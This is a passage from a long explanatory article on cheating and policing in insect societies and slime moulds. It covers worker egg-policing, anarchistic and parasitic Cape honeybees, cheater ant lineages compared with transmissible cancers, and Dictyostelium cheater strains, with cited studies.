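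In the small cells, the share of males that were workers' sons differed strikingly with the stage of the colony. It was 0%, 0% and 8% in the three least complete nests, and between 49% and 100% in the other eight. The three queens that had mated only once illustrate the problem with the earlier conclusion. Two of them had the least complete and third least complete nests, with no workers' sons in the sample. The other queen had a nearly finished nest, in which every male from the small cells was a worker's son.

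Bonckaert and colleagues also checked whether workers' smell could reveal how often their mother had mated. Daughters of several fathers might smell more varied than daughters of one, but the variety of waxy compounds on the workers' bodies did not depend on relatedness, so the wasps probably couldn't tell. The 2000 result may have been due to chance in which colonies were sampled and when, although the two populations could also really differ.

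Evidence from ants doesn't much support the relatedness prediction either. Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which differences between colonies contradict it. In three of these species, workers adjust the colony's ratio of females to males according to relatedness. They can evidently detect differences in relatedness, but they don't use them to decide whose sons to raise.

Relatedness could still be a reason why policing evolved, although these findings remove what would have been the cleanest evidence for it. Selection can favour a fixed habit of policing in a species whose queens usually mate many times, even if no worker can tell how many times her own mother mated.

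### Policing when the queen mates once

In many species with once-mated queens, the queen does some of the policing herself. She gains from it however many times she mates, as long as the colony is small enough for her to patrol. Across the 48 species, queen policing is more common where workers are more closely related to each other's sons, the reverse of the pattern for worker policing.

Wenseleers and colleagues filmed tree wasp colonies of 37 to 184 workers. The queen did about half of the egg-eating and the workers did the rest. Both also attacked workers that were laying. Workers stopped 43 of 299 attempts to lay, and the queen stopped 19. Workers laid half of the male eggs in these colonies, but earlier genetic work had found that they produce only about 10% of the adult males. In the common wasp, whose colonies can reach 3,000 workers, queens do not police.

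Tree wasp queens rarely mate more than once, so policing by workers needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that it makes the colony more efficient, because workers that lay eggs neglect other tasks and spend time fighting over the chance to lay. Hammond and Keller add that without policing, a colony may have more male larvae than it can feed, or workers may replace the queen's female eggs with their own male ones.

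The sex ratio may also explain policing. If the queen has mated only once, a worker is related by ¾ to her sisters and ¼ to her brothers, so she gains if the colony raises more new queens and fewer males. If she cannot tell the sex of the queen's eggs, eating them risks killing sisters. Worker-laid eggs are always male, so she can eat those without that risk, and this reduces the number of males before the colony has used any food on them. Policing benefits her this way only if the colony puts the resources it saves into females rather than into more of the queen's sons.

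The remaining possibility is that the police are clearing the way for eggs of their own.

### Police that lay eggs

Even when the queen has mated only once, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to another worker's. A worker that lays eggs can therefore gain by eating a sister's egg, which frees space or food for one of her own. Biologists call this selfish policing because the workers doing it also cheat. Stroeymeyt and colleagues described it in a *Temnothorax* ant in 2007, and the most detailed evidence comes from a bumblebee.

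In *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012) studied *Bombus terrestris*, whose queens mate once. Workers do not lay eggs until a point late in the season called the competition point. The team marked every bee in ten colonies and recorded which ones laid eggs and which ate eggs after that point.

Workers then laid 2.62 eggs per colony per hour, more than twice the queen's 1.18. But the team saw 211 egg-eating events, all at wax cells known to contain only workers' eggs. Two-thirds of those eggs were gone within 20 minutes, and only about 7% were never eaten. From these rates the team expected 13% of males to be workers' sons, and genetic tests showed that 9% of adult males were.

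The queen ate about half of the eggs. Workers seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%. Many of those other workers were probably layers too, because 39% of the ones dissected had active ovaries. Of the 22 egg-eating workers, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 workers never seen eating an egg. This is good evidence of a link between laying and policing, though five of the egg-eaters had inactive ovaries. Zanette and colleagues suggest that these bees may have been preparing to lay later.

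The team could also rule out some rival explanations. Workers' eggs hatched about as often as queens' eggs in an incubator (58% against 61%), so the bees were not just removing eggs that were unlikely to hatch. An earlier experiment had found little or no harm to the colony when bumblebee workers reproduce, which counts against the explanation that policing makes the colony more efficient.

To find out how workers recognise the eggs, the team moved eggs between wax cells built by queens and cells built by workers, then put the cells into other colonies. Within 20 hours, workers destroyed all 24 cells in which the eggs and wax both came from workers. They destroyed between 67% and 83% of the cells where the eggs, the wax or both came from a queen, so either one gave the eggs some protection. They also opened a third of the control cells, in which the team had only taken out a colony's own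 eggs and put them back, so handling accounts for some of the loss.

Selfishness may explain why laying workers eat eggs, but it doesn't by itself explain why they spare the queen's. A worker is less closely related to the queen's sons than to her sisters' sons, so a selfish worker should be more eager to eat the queen's male eggs than her sisters' eggs. In these colonies, laying workers seldom or never ate the queen's male eggs. Perhaps workers spare any egg that smells of the queen, which would protect their sisters earlier in the season, when the queen's eggs are female.

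Bumblebee policing may also target eggs laid by outsiders. Workers sometimes drift into other colonies and lay eggs that are unrelated to everyone in the nest. Holland, Zanette and colleagues, in *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, put 744 worker-laid eggs into ten colonies at different stages. Colonies policed even before their competition point, when their own workers do not lay. Then, 15% of outsiders' eggs were left after 20 hours, compared with 24% of eggs from the colony's own workers. After the competition point, this difference disappeared. A defence against intruders would explain why policing is active so early, but only 1–3% of workers in wild colonies are outsiders, which Zanette and colleagues thought too few to account for policing in general.

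In the bumblebee *Bombus wilmattae*, workers produce about 85% of the males, and up to eight workers in a colony have sons, according to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*. Workers of this species largely win the contest with the queen, whereas policing removes most of the workers' sons in the previous bumblebee, even though relatedness is high in both species.

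### Ants that attack the layer

In some ants, workers attack another worker that lays eggs, and her ovaries can shrink as a result. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* calls such attacks physical policing, to distinguish them from egg policing.

When the queen of an Indian jumping ant (*Harpegnathos saltator*) colony dies, workers fight ritual duels, and the winners mate and become the new egg-layers. Biologists call these workers gamergates, and a colony supports several of them. Monnin, Ratnieks and Jones (2002), in *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant*, note that other workers seize and hold nestmates whose ovaries are becoming active, probably to keep a good balance between layers and workers, since gamergates do less work. A 2025 paper by Haight and Liebig, listed in the Liebig Lab's *Publications*, likewise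 reports that reproductive workers of this ant move around less.

Even a fully fertile gamergate can go back to being a worker. *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants* reports that gamergates reverted when placed in colonies with established egg-layers, where the workers policed them harshly. The reverted gamergates lived for 188 days, compared with medians of about 1,100 days for gamergates and 217 for ordinary workers. Their worker nestmates lived for 184 days, so the shortfall of about a month relative to ordinary workers is not specific to the ants under attack. The researchers suggest that the policing may have stressed the whole colony.

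### A challenger marked for punishment

In *Dinoponera quadriceps*, an ant without a queen caste, the top female, called the gamergate, directs the policing. A colony has one gamergate and about 80 workers. Three to five high-ranking workers do little work and wait for a chance to replace her. If one of them challenges her, the gamergate may rub her sting against the challenger without stinging, leaving a secretion from a gland in the gamergate's abdomen. Low-ranking workers then often take turns biting the challenger's legs and antennae and holding her still, for as long as three or four days. The challenger typically loses her rank and her chance to reproduce, and sometimes she dies.

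Monnin and colleagues tested whether the secretion triggers the attack. They dissected glands from gamergates, from second-ranking workers and from low-ranking workers, and smeared half a gland onto a second-ranking worker in a different colony. Low-ranking workers seized her more often and held her longer when the secretion came from a gamergate than when it came from either of the other groups. The treated worker lost her high rank in four of nine trials with gamergate secretion and in two of 27 trials with the others.

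Since the secretion came from strangers, the mark isn't specific to a colony or to one gamergate. Because the researchers chose the victim, the experiment also shows that the low-rankers respond to the mark itself and don't need to have seen a challenge.

Low-ranking workers have a reason to take part because they are usually the gamergate's daughters. She mates once, so their average relatedness to her offspring is 0.5 (¾ for females and ¼ for males). If one of their sisters took over, they would be related to her offspring by only 0.375. The colony would also lose about six weeks while the new gamergate mated and her ovaries developed. The challenger is as closely related to her mother's offspring as to her own, so replacing her mother does not in itself benefit her. But if another high-ranker took over first, the challenger would be raising a sister's offspring, which gives her a reason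 to challenge her mother early.

Second-ranking workers seem unable to make the full mixture needed to mark the gamergate in return, perhaps because making it requires fully active ovaries. Monnin and colleagues add that if forged marks often led to takeovers, low-ranking workers would do better to ignore the mark, and it would stop working.

### Smelling fertile

Most ants have no gamergate to point out the cheater, so workers must recognise her themselves. The waxy hydrocarbons on an ant's body change as her ovaries develop. Dietemann, Liebig and colleagues (2005), in *Changes in the cuticular hydrocarbons of incipient reproductives*, found that in the bulldog ant *Myrmecia gulosa* these changes coincide with the start of policing. This correlation doesn't show that workers recognise cheaters by their hydrocarbons, because a worker with active ovaries may also behave differently.

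In 2009, Smith, Hölldobler and Liebig tested whether the smell of fertility alone provokes policing in the desert ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli*. They took workers that were not reproducing and applied a synthetic version of a hydrocarbon typical of fertile ants. Nestmates attacked the treated workers in colonies with a queen, but not in queenless colonies, where workers had begun to lay eggs. So in a colony that polices, the smell is enough to provoke an attack on a worker that isn't reproducing. The researchers argued that a real cheater can't easily hide the smell, because the chemistry that produces it is tied to her ovarian activity.

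The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, is the clearest case of policing without any benefit from relatedness. It has no queens, and workers produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so all the members of a colony are nearly identical genetically. The workers lay eggs at the same time, then look after the larvae together, while signals from the larvae normally shut down their ovaries. Teseo and colleagues found in 2013 that a few workers stay fertile during the larval phase despite these signals, and that their nestmates attack and kill them. The victims were genetically the same as their killers but carried distinctive hydrocarbons, which may be how the others detect them.

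A worker in such a colony is as closely related to a nestmate's offspring as to her own, so she gains nothing by replacing one with the other, and selfish policing makes no sense either. The remaining explanation is efficiency, because a colony whose members lay at the wrong time loses the cycle that its brood care depends on. It is doubtful that the victims are cheaters, since their extra eggs carry the same genes as everyone else's. Killing them is more like a body destroying its own faulty cells. In another asexual ant, *Pristomyrmex*, the cheaters belong to a separate lineage, so their genes do gain at the workers' expense.

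## Worker lineages that escape policing

In a very few honeybee colonies, called anarchistic colonies, many of the males are workers' sons even though there is a healthy queen. *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002) gives their frequency as about one colony in 1,000 to 10,000. Beekeepers can find them because many hives contain a queen excluder, a grid that workers can pass through but the larger queen cannot. If male larvae are growing above the excluder while the queen lays below it, their mothers are probably workers. Ratnieks had inspected more than 1,000 colonies with excluders in 18 years of beekeeping and seen this only twice.

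### Anarchistic honeybees

Unlike ordinary workers, anarchistic workers have active ovaries even when a queen is present, and other workers seldom remove their eggs. *Worker reproduction in honey-bees (Apis) and the anarchic syndrome* (Barron, Oldroyd and Ratnieks, 2001) describes anarchy as a counterstrategy against policing.

In *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000) compared eggs from queens, from ordinary workers in queenless colonies and from anarchistic workers. They put all three kinds into normal and anarchistic colonies, each with a queen. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs lasted more than two hours. The anarchists' eggs survived much better, in some trials as well as the queens' eggs.

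Workers in anarchistic colonies also generally removed fewer worker-laid eggs than workers in normal colonies did, whether anarchists or ordinary workers had laid them. This leniency can't fully explain the anarchists' success, because their eggs also survived better than ordinary workers' eggs under the same police. Anarchists' eggs may carry a mark more like the queen's, but researchers would have to identify the queen's mark to find out.

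Breeders can make anarchy common by selecting for it. Benjamin Oldroyd and K. E. Osborne reported on one such programme in 1999, and *Measuring the cost of worker reproduction in honeybees*, by Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd, describes a selected line in which workers reproduce at high rates. Honeybees therefore have the genetic variation that anarchy would need to spread, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why it is rare.

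The best-studied wild case came from a novice beekeeper in Widnes, England. In April 1999 he asked an internet newsgroup why there were larvae above his queen excluder. Ratnieks visited and found many eggs and hundreds of larvae and pupae there, all male. The queen's paint mark dated her to before 1999, so the workers had not started laying during a recent gap between queens.

Châline and colleagues then tested 96 male pupae from above the excluder at 17 genetic markers. A worker's son can look like a queen's son because, at each marker, he has an even chance of inheriting the copy his mother got from the queen. If l markers can distinguish his maternal grandfather's copy from the queen's, the chance of identifying him as a worker's son is 1 − 0.5^l. This chance averaged 99.2% across the colony. The team identified 95 of the 96 males as workers' sons. The last was probably one too, since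 there was a 54% chance of missing at least one worker's son in a sample that size.

Below the queen excluder, where the queen could lay, 11 of 24 males were workers' sons, so separation from the queen had not caused the workers to lay.

At least 19 workers, fathered by at least eight of the queen's 16 mates, had produced the males. One mate's daughters made up about 2% of the workers sampled but produced 36% of the males whose family the team could identify. Another mate's daughters made up 13% of the workers but produced only 3% of those males. These differences are further evidence that genes influence anarchy. In two wild Australian colonies studied by other researchers, almost all the workers' sons came from the daughters of a single male.

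### Why anarchy stays rare

The number of families that lay affects whether anarchy benefits the workers involved. Suppose the daughters of k males share the laying equally, and each worker produces only a tiny fraction of the eggs. A laying worker's average relatedness to the workers' sons is then 1/8 + 1/(4k). This is the earlier formula for nephews, except that k now counts only the queen's mates whose daughters lay. With one laying family, the average is 0.375, compared with her relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons. With two families, both are 0.25, and with more than two, the laying workers would be better off as a group if the queen produced all the males.

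The British colony was past that point. Châline and colleagues calculated that even in the most productive family, if five workers shared the laying equally, their average relatedness to the colony's males, including their own sons, was only 0.238. Yet each layer was still more closely related to those males than her non-laying sisters were. Once others are laying, a worker can gain by laying too, even though the layers collectively lose.

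The queen's mates benefit in either case. A queen's son has no father, so her mates' genes normally reach later generations only through her daughters. When workers lay eggs, those genes are also passed to the colony's males. Châline and colleagues compare anarchy to a selfish gene that spreads at the expense of its host, and they expect selection to favour other genes that restore control.

This argument explains why anarchy might not take over a population, but not why it is as rare as one colony in 1,000. When a gene for anarchy is rare, a queen usually mates with at most one male that carries it. Only one family then lays, as in the Australian colonies, and that family gains. Châline and colleagues accept that the rarity is still a puzzle.

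One possible explanation is that anarchy depends on several genes. In the British colony, workers seemed to inherit the tendency from both parents. An anarchist's sons can spread her genes only by mating with queens from other colonies, and each mating breaks up the combination that made her successful. A Cape honeybee worker can pass on her combination of genes intact.

### Daughters without mating

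The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, is native to the far south of South Africa. Its workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, which biologists call thelytoky. When the egg cell divides, two of the resulting nuclei fuse, giving the egg two sets of chromosomes without sperm. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, this happens in more than 99% of eggs laid by Cape workers, compared with fewer than 1% of eggs laid by workers of other honeybees.

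One gene seems to control the switch to asexual reproduction. The University of Sydney's *Virgin birth has scientists buzzing* (2020) identifies it as GB45239, on chromosome 11. Researchers bred crosses and sequenced the genomes of daughters that workers produced without mating, along with those of the daughters' parents and grandparents. According to the University of Sydney's *Sex and the single bee*, all the daughters carried markers linked to GB45239, and no other part of the genome showed an association. Among honeybees from around the world, only Cape bees had these markers.

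An earlier study had attributed thelytoky to a change in another gene, GB46427, on chromosome 1. *Attack of the dark clones* (Patterson Rosa, Eimanifar and colleagues, 2021) notes that later work on a gene in the same region found differences linked to subspecies and colour but no apparent effect on how workers reproduce. Cape bees differ from neighbouring bees in many ways, so a gene for dark colour can easily be mistaken for a gene for thelytoky. Crosses help because they separate traits that occur together in the wild.

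A worker needs more than thelytoky to be a successful parasite. Cape workers also tend to have more ovarioles, the egg-producing tubes of the ovary, and can develop queen-like pheromones. They lay many eggs and can live for three to five months (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002, *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*). A worker with active ovaries and queen-like pheromones is called a pseudoqueen.

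### A clone that spreads between colonies

Cape workers were taking over other bees' colonies long before the current outbreak. A 1912 South African report describes them invading colonies of Italian honeybees. The large-scale damage began in 1990, when beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into the range of another subspecies, the African honeybee *A. m. scutellata*. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) report in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that all the parasites killing colonies there descend from a single worker.

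The genetic evidence that the parasites descend from a single worker is that they have no more than two variants at almost every marker, which is as many as one bee can carry. Chromosomes exchange segments when eggs form, so the parasites aren't perfectly identical, and biologists call them a pseudo-clone. Beekeepers had moved many Cape colonies, and Neumann and Hepburn suggest that severe competition between parasitic strains may have made the surviving one especially harmful.

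A parasite first has to reach a new colony. In one experiment that Neumann and Hepburn describe, researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, African and hybrid colonies and searched for them ten days later. They found 579 in other colonies at the same site, mostly because of small errors in finding their way home. Another 89 had reached other sites, and Cape workers did this more often than the rest, which suggests that some actively look for hosts. Parasites can also travel with swarms, which sometimes merge with established colonies.

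Guard bees at the hive entrance inspect arrivals, but the parasites don't seem to need any special ability to get past them. In *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis)*, Beekman, Wossler and colleagues presented strange workers to the guards of African colonies. The guards let in 15% of the Cape workers and 18% of the African ones. If a few parasites can start an infestation, 15% is enough for them to do so. Beekeepers also help parasites bypass the guards by smoking and opening hives, splitting colonies or moving combs between them.

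Once inside a host colony, parasitic workers tend to keep away from the queen. They get food from the host workers, and their ovaries become active even though the queen is present. Host workers attack some of them, but the survivors begin to lay eggs.

Martin and colleagues found that the parasites' eggs evade policing, and where the parasites lay them may help too. Neumann, Pirk and Hepburn (2003), in *Spatial differences in worker policing facilitate social parasitism of Cape honeybee workers*, confined the queens of three African and three Cape colonies to the bottom box of the hive and compared egg removal there with egg removal in the top box. Both subspecies policed workers' eggs near the queen. In the top box, the African workers showed no significant preference for removing workers' eggs over queens' eggs, though a difference would be hard to detect with three colonies. In infested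 African colonies, the parasites' larvae usually first appear away from the queen, where this weak policing would favour them.

The host workers then feed the parasites' larvae more than their own. The new parasites do little foraging or nursing, so the colony gains egg-layers but loses the labour it needs to raise young. Fighting breaks out, and at some point the host queen disappears, although researchers do not know which bees are responsible. Pheromones from the pseudoqueens stop the hosts from raising a replacement, and laying workers can't match a normal queen's output. The colony dies after about nine weeks on average, but can last up to four months. The remaining parasites often leave in a swarm and can then infest another colony.

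A parasite that kills its host quickly has less time to reach the next one. The clone seems to kill faster than Cape workers from one population in their native range, but its workers spread less efficiently between colonies. Pseudoqueens tend to stay on the comb, much as real queens do. Beekeepers' movement of hives probably makes up for this, since commercial beekeepers who move their hives have had more infestations than hobbyists who keep theirs in one place.

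### The damage and the hosts' response

Neumann and Hepburn cite estimates from 1993 that Cape workers had taken over 30,000 African colonies on South Africa's inland plateau. In *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) report that thousands of colonies have been lost each year since 1990 and that the clone has affected about 275,000 square kilometres. The news site ZME Science reported in 2020 that the invasions are believed to destroy at least 10,000 commercial colonies a year.

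It is less clear how bad the infestation is now. In 2020, *Genetic diversity and population structure of two subspecies of western honey bees* still listed Cape bees as a significant problem in northern South Africa. A year later, Patterson Rosa and colleagues wrote of a calamity that had plagued the country's beekeepers in the past. Researchers would need to survey infested colonies repeatedly to find out whether the clone has declined. Colony losses alone can't show this, because colonies also die for other reasons.

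African colonies have some defence. In 2004, Neumann and Pirk put newly emerged workers into four small African colonies, removed the survivors after ten days, and introduced a new batch 36 hours later. Between the first and second rounds, the average share of workers lost each day rose from 19.7% to 39.4% for clone workers, from 16.8% to 31.4% for Cape workers from outside the clone, and from 13.8% to 21.3% for unrelated African workers.

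Cape workers need about six and a half days to become reproductively active. If the average daily losses stayed constant, about 24% of the clone workers would last that long in the first round but only 4% in the second. Neumann and Pirk conclude that colonies may learn to recognise parasites. But every colony went through both rounds, so the experiment can't separate learning from a general decline in tolerance of newcomers. Still, the larger increase for the parasites suggests that the response was at least partly specific to them.

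Even 4% may be too many if new parasites keep arriving. The test also used young bees placed inside the hive, while natural invaders come from outside and may already be developing queen-like pheromones.

### Policing without a relatedness benefit

Thelytoky changes the reasons for policing within the Cape bee's own colonies. A worker's daughter inherits almost all of her mother's genes and none from a father, so other workers are as closely related to her as they are to her mother, who is their sister. If the queen has ten mates, the average relatedness between sisters is 0.30. The queen's new daughters are also sisters of the workers, so workers are on average as closely related to them as to another worker's daughters.

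| Who lays the egg | Worker's relatedness to it, if workers lay sons | Worker's relatedness to it, if workers lay daughters |
|---|---|---|
| The worker herself | 0.50 | About 1 |
| Another worker in her colony | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The queen (an egg of the same sex) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A Cape worker is thus no more closely related to the queen's daughters than to other workers' daughters, however many times the queen has mated. She also has more to gain from laying her own eggs. If relatedness were the only reason to police, we would expect little or no policing in Cape colonies.

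Beekman, Good and Allsopp (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, moved queens' and workers' eggs into three Cape honeybee colonies with queens and found that policing varied between them. One colony did not remove the workers' eggs, the first time anyone had reported this in a honeybee colony with a queen. The colonies seemed to differ in how much African honeybee ancestry they had, which might explain the variation, but three colonies are too few to test this.

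Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks, in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, found clearer evidence of policing. Both Cape and African colonies removed eggs laid by workers of either subspecies. They concluded that egg-laying by workers probably makes the colony less efficient, which would favour policing even without a relatedness benefit. This supports one of the explanations for policing in wasps whose queens mate once.

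Other explanations are possible. Cape bees may have inherited policing from ancestors whose workers laid sons, or acquired it by interbreeding with African bees. Cape workers also parasitise colonies of their own subspecies, and an intruder's eggs are unrelated to the workers that would raise them. A colony could therefore gain from eating workers' eggs if enough of them came from intruders. Cape colonies show that policing can persist without the usual relatedness benefit, but measuring the harm from laying workers would test the efficiency explanation more directly.

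These results also show that African colonies can recognise at least some Cape workers' eggs. This fits the finding that parasites evade policing if the clone's eggs are harder to recognise than those of ordinary Cape workers, or if the parasites choose better places to lay.

Policing can therefore fail because workers have too little reason to do it or because they can't recognise what they should remove. The Cape colony that left workers' eggs alone may have had too little reason to police. The African hosts have a very strong reason, since the parasites are unrelated to them and will destroy the colony, but they often fail to detect the eggs. A greater benefit from policing would do little to help these hosts unless it also led them to evolve to be better at recognising parasites.

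### Cheater ants and contagious cancers

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* also has a cheater lineage that moves between colonies. The species has no queens. Young workers produce daughters without mating, then do the colony's other work as they get older. The cheaters, found in some colonies, are larger and have more ovarioles. They lay more eggs and do hardly anything else.

Researchers tested whether large ants were genetically different from their nestmates, since they might instead be a specialised reproductive caste that benefits everyone. Of the 30 genetic types in the study population, one consisted entirely of large ants in samples taken over several years. The same type appeared in several colonies whose other members had different genes, which suggests that the lineage moves between colonies. A few ants from ordinary lineages were also large, perhaps because they had eaten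 more as larvae, so size alone doesn't identify a cheater.

The cheaters reproduce more than their nestmates, but the other ants produce fewer offspring in colonies with a higher proportion of cheaters. A lineage confined to one colony would eventually suffer from this decline. *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* (Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues, 2011) estimated that the cheaters had persisted for 200 to 9,200 generations. Even 200 generations is far too long for a brief outbreak in a few colonies.

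It is uncertain how the cheaters enter new colonies, because this ant usually keeps strangers out. But colonies can contain unrelated members, and *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes cooperation among them. If colonies merge, cheaters could enter along with ordinary workers. Cheaters have less opportunity to enter colonies of the clonal raider ant, which also reproduces without mating. In *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013) found that each colony they studied contained only one lineage, with an average relatedness of 0.99, and that workers effectively recognised and rejected foreign ants.

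*Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) compares worker policing to the body's defences against cancer, and social parasites such as the Cape bee to transmissible cancers, in which living tumour cells spread between dogs or between Tasmanian devils. An ordinary tumour dies with its host because the next generation starts from a single egg and sperm. Similarly, most insect colonies start with one mated queen, so a lineage of cheating workers usually can't get into the next colony unless it becomes a parasite.

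Being closely related to their hosts can help both transmissible tumours and parasitic Cape honeybee workers avoid detection. A transmissible tumour comes from the same species as most of its victims, and Cape workers use many of the same chemical signals as African honeybees. According to *Transmissible cancer and the evolution of sex*, some tumours also reduce the surface markers that immune systems use to recognise foreign cells, and low genetic diversity among the hosts makes recognition harder. Researchers have not yet shown that the eggs of Cape parasites escape detection by hiding a comparable cue.

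Transmissible cancers vary in how much harm they do. The dog tumour has persisted for centuries and usually does little lasting damage, while the facial tumour of Tasmanian devils has threatened the species' survival. The ant cheaters are closer to the dog tumour, since they have coexisted with ordinary workers in one population for at least 25 years. The Cape clone kills its hosts much faster, and beekeepers have carried it to new ones.

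## Cheater strains in the slime mould Dictyostelium

Most animals grow from a single fertilised egg, but the soil-dwelling slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms its body from separate cells that gather. These cells need not be related, so a cheater strain can enter a new body each time they gather.

Starving amoebae release a chemical that attracts others, and tens or hundreds of thousands of cells collect in a mound. The mound becomes a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. After it stops, the cells at the front form a stalk. The rest climb it and turn into spores, which can survive cold, drought and digestion by animals. Biologists call the stalk and its spores a fruiting body.

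The stalk cells leave no descendants, but the stalk they form benefits the spores. *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which fruit flies spread spores less effectively after researchers knocked the fruiting bodies over. Slugs can also cross gaps in the soil that single cells can't, and their coat of slime protects them from predatory worms.

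Bacterial cheaters often produce less of a secreted public good, whereas an amoeba strain that takes more than its fair share of the spores contributes fewer cells to the stalk.

### How strains cheat

Strassmann, Zhu and Queller tested wild amoebae for cheating in *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2000). They collected clones (lineages of genetically identical cells) from one field population, mixed them in the laboratory, and used genetic markers to identify which clone had produced the spores. The clones readily formed fruiting bodies together, and half of the mixtures had a clear cheater and a clear victim.

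Fixed cheaters get more than their share because they always make less stalk, even when they are alone. Facultative cheaters change their behaviour when mixed with another strain. They either put fewer of their own cells into the stalk (self-promotion) or cause their partner to put in more (coercion).

Suppose two strains each supply 50,000 cells, and each would normally turn 80% of them into spores. If one strain promotes itself by turning 90% of its cells into spores, it makes 45,000 spores to its partner's 40,000. If it coerces its partner into turning only 70% into spores, it makes 40,000 to its partner's 35,000. The cheater gets about 53% of the spores either way, but self-promotion leaves 15,000 cells for the stalk, while coercion leaves 25,000. Stalk height can therefore help researchers tell whether a strain cheats by self-promotion or coercion.

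Obligate cheaters can't make a proper fruiting body by themselves, so they need another strain to exploit. The *fbxA* mutant described earlier is the best-known example. These strains threaten cooperation most, because if they replaced all the others, no cells would be left to build stalks.

In *Facultative cheater mutants reveal the genetic complexity* (2008), Santorelli and colleagues disabled genes at random in a large pool of amoebae to find out how many genes could produce a cheater when disabled. They took the pool through several rounds of fruiting and looked for mutants that had become more common. They kept only those that could still fruit normally alone, which excluded obligate cheaters. According to Medina and colleagues, the screen produced 167 candidate genes. Santorelli's team examined 31 confirmed cheater genes more closely, and in 45% of them the mutation did not significantly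 change how many spores the strain produced alone.

One of these mutants, *chtB*, makes nearly 60% of the spores when it supplies half the cells. A strain that made no stalk but didn't affect its partner would make only 56% (50,000 spores to 40,000), so *chtB* may also reduce its partner's spore production. Researchers found no defect in its shape, spore production or spore germination. *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Khare and Shaulsky, 2010) describes another mutant as a strong facultative cheater. This mutant also seems to fruit normally alone. Because there are so many ways to cheat, some apparently without harming the cheater, something must be keeping cheaters from taking over.

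### High relatedness in wild fruiting bodies

The simplest explanation is that wild cheaters rarely meet strains they can cheat. *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007) tested this using fruiting bodies collected mostly from deer dung in the mountains of Virginia.

Researchers first analysed the DNA of 88 whole fruiting bodies, of which 68 (77%) appeared to contain a single clone. Even on cautious assumptions about the rest, average relatedness within a fruiting body was at least 0.86. They then grew 1,039 individual spores from another 75 fruiting bodies. Of these fruiting bodies, 92% contained a single clone, and relatedness was 0.975, compared with about 0.3 between honeybee workers.

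The team then tested whether relatedness that high would stop the *fbxA* mutant. They mixed the mutant with its normal parent strain at 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells, and it took more than its share of the spores every time. They calculated the mutant's fitness by multiplying its advantage within the group by the group's output, to account for the harm it does to the whole group. They then compared this with the fitness of normal cells in groups of their own.

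When a mutant is very rare in the population, its relatedness to its groupmates equals its share of the group, so mutants that make up 25% of a group have a relatedness of 0.25. The *fbxA* mutant did better than normal cells when relatedness was below about 0.25 and worse when it was higher. It could therefore invade and ruin a well-mixed population, but not one with the relatedness that the team measured in the wild.

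Gilbert and colleagues also worked out how harmful a cheater can be to itself and still spread. They assumed that a quarter of the cells die in the stalk, slightly more than the usual estimate, which gives a normal cell a 0.75 chance of becoming a spore. A cheater that avoids the stalk completely has a chance of 1 in a mixed fruiting body. Among its own clone its chance is 0.75(1 − k), where k is the proportion of its spores that it loses because of its defect. If a fraction c of its cells end up among their own clone, it spreads when

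0.75c(1 − k) + (1 − c) > 0.75

which is the same as

k < (1 − c)/(3c)

If c is 0.77, as in the first sample, the cheater can spread only if it loses less than 10% of its spores when alone. If c is 0.92, the limit is about 3%. *fbxA* mutants make few or no spores alone, so their loss is far above both limits.

Researchers tested the prediction that seriously defective cheaters are absent from the wild. They grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally.

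High relatedness doesn't control every cheater. If k is zero, the cheater spreads whenever there is any mixing, so high relatedness doesn't explain the absence of mutants like *chtB*. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the cheaters it fails to stop do the least damage.

### Evolution among strangers

If high relatedness protects cooperation, removing it should let cheaters evolve. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested this in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011). They started 24 lines from one laboratory strain. In each of 31 rounds, they collected about a million spores from a line, mixed them thoroughly and let them hatch, feed and fruit again. A new mutant would therefore be mostly among cells that lacked its mutation.

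In *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) searched these lines for the mutations responsible. They recount that after about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer fruit alone, and the highest share in any line was 69%.

In the 2011 study, researchers tested whether some cells might have lost the ability to fruit simply because mutations had damaged it. As Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes, they grew 90 other lines, starting each new plate from one small patch of cells picked at random. The amoebae never fruited during the experiment, so selection had little chance to remove mutations that harmed fruiting. After almost 1,000 generations, all 90 lines could still fruit.

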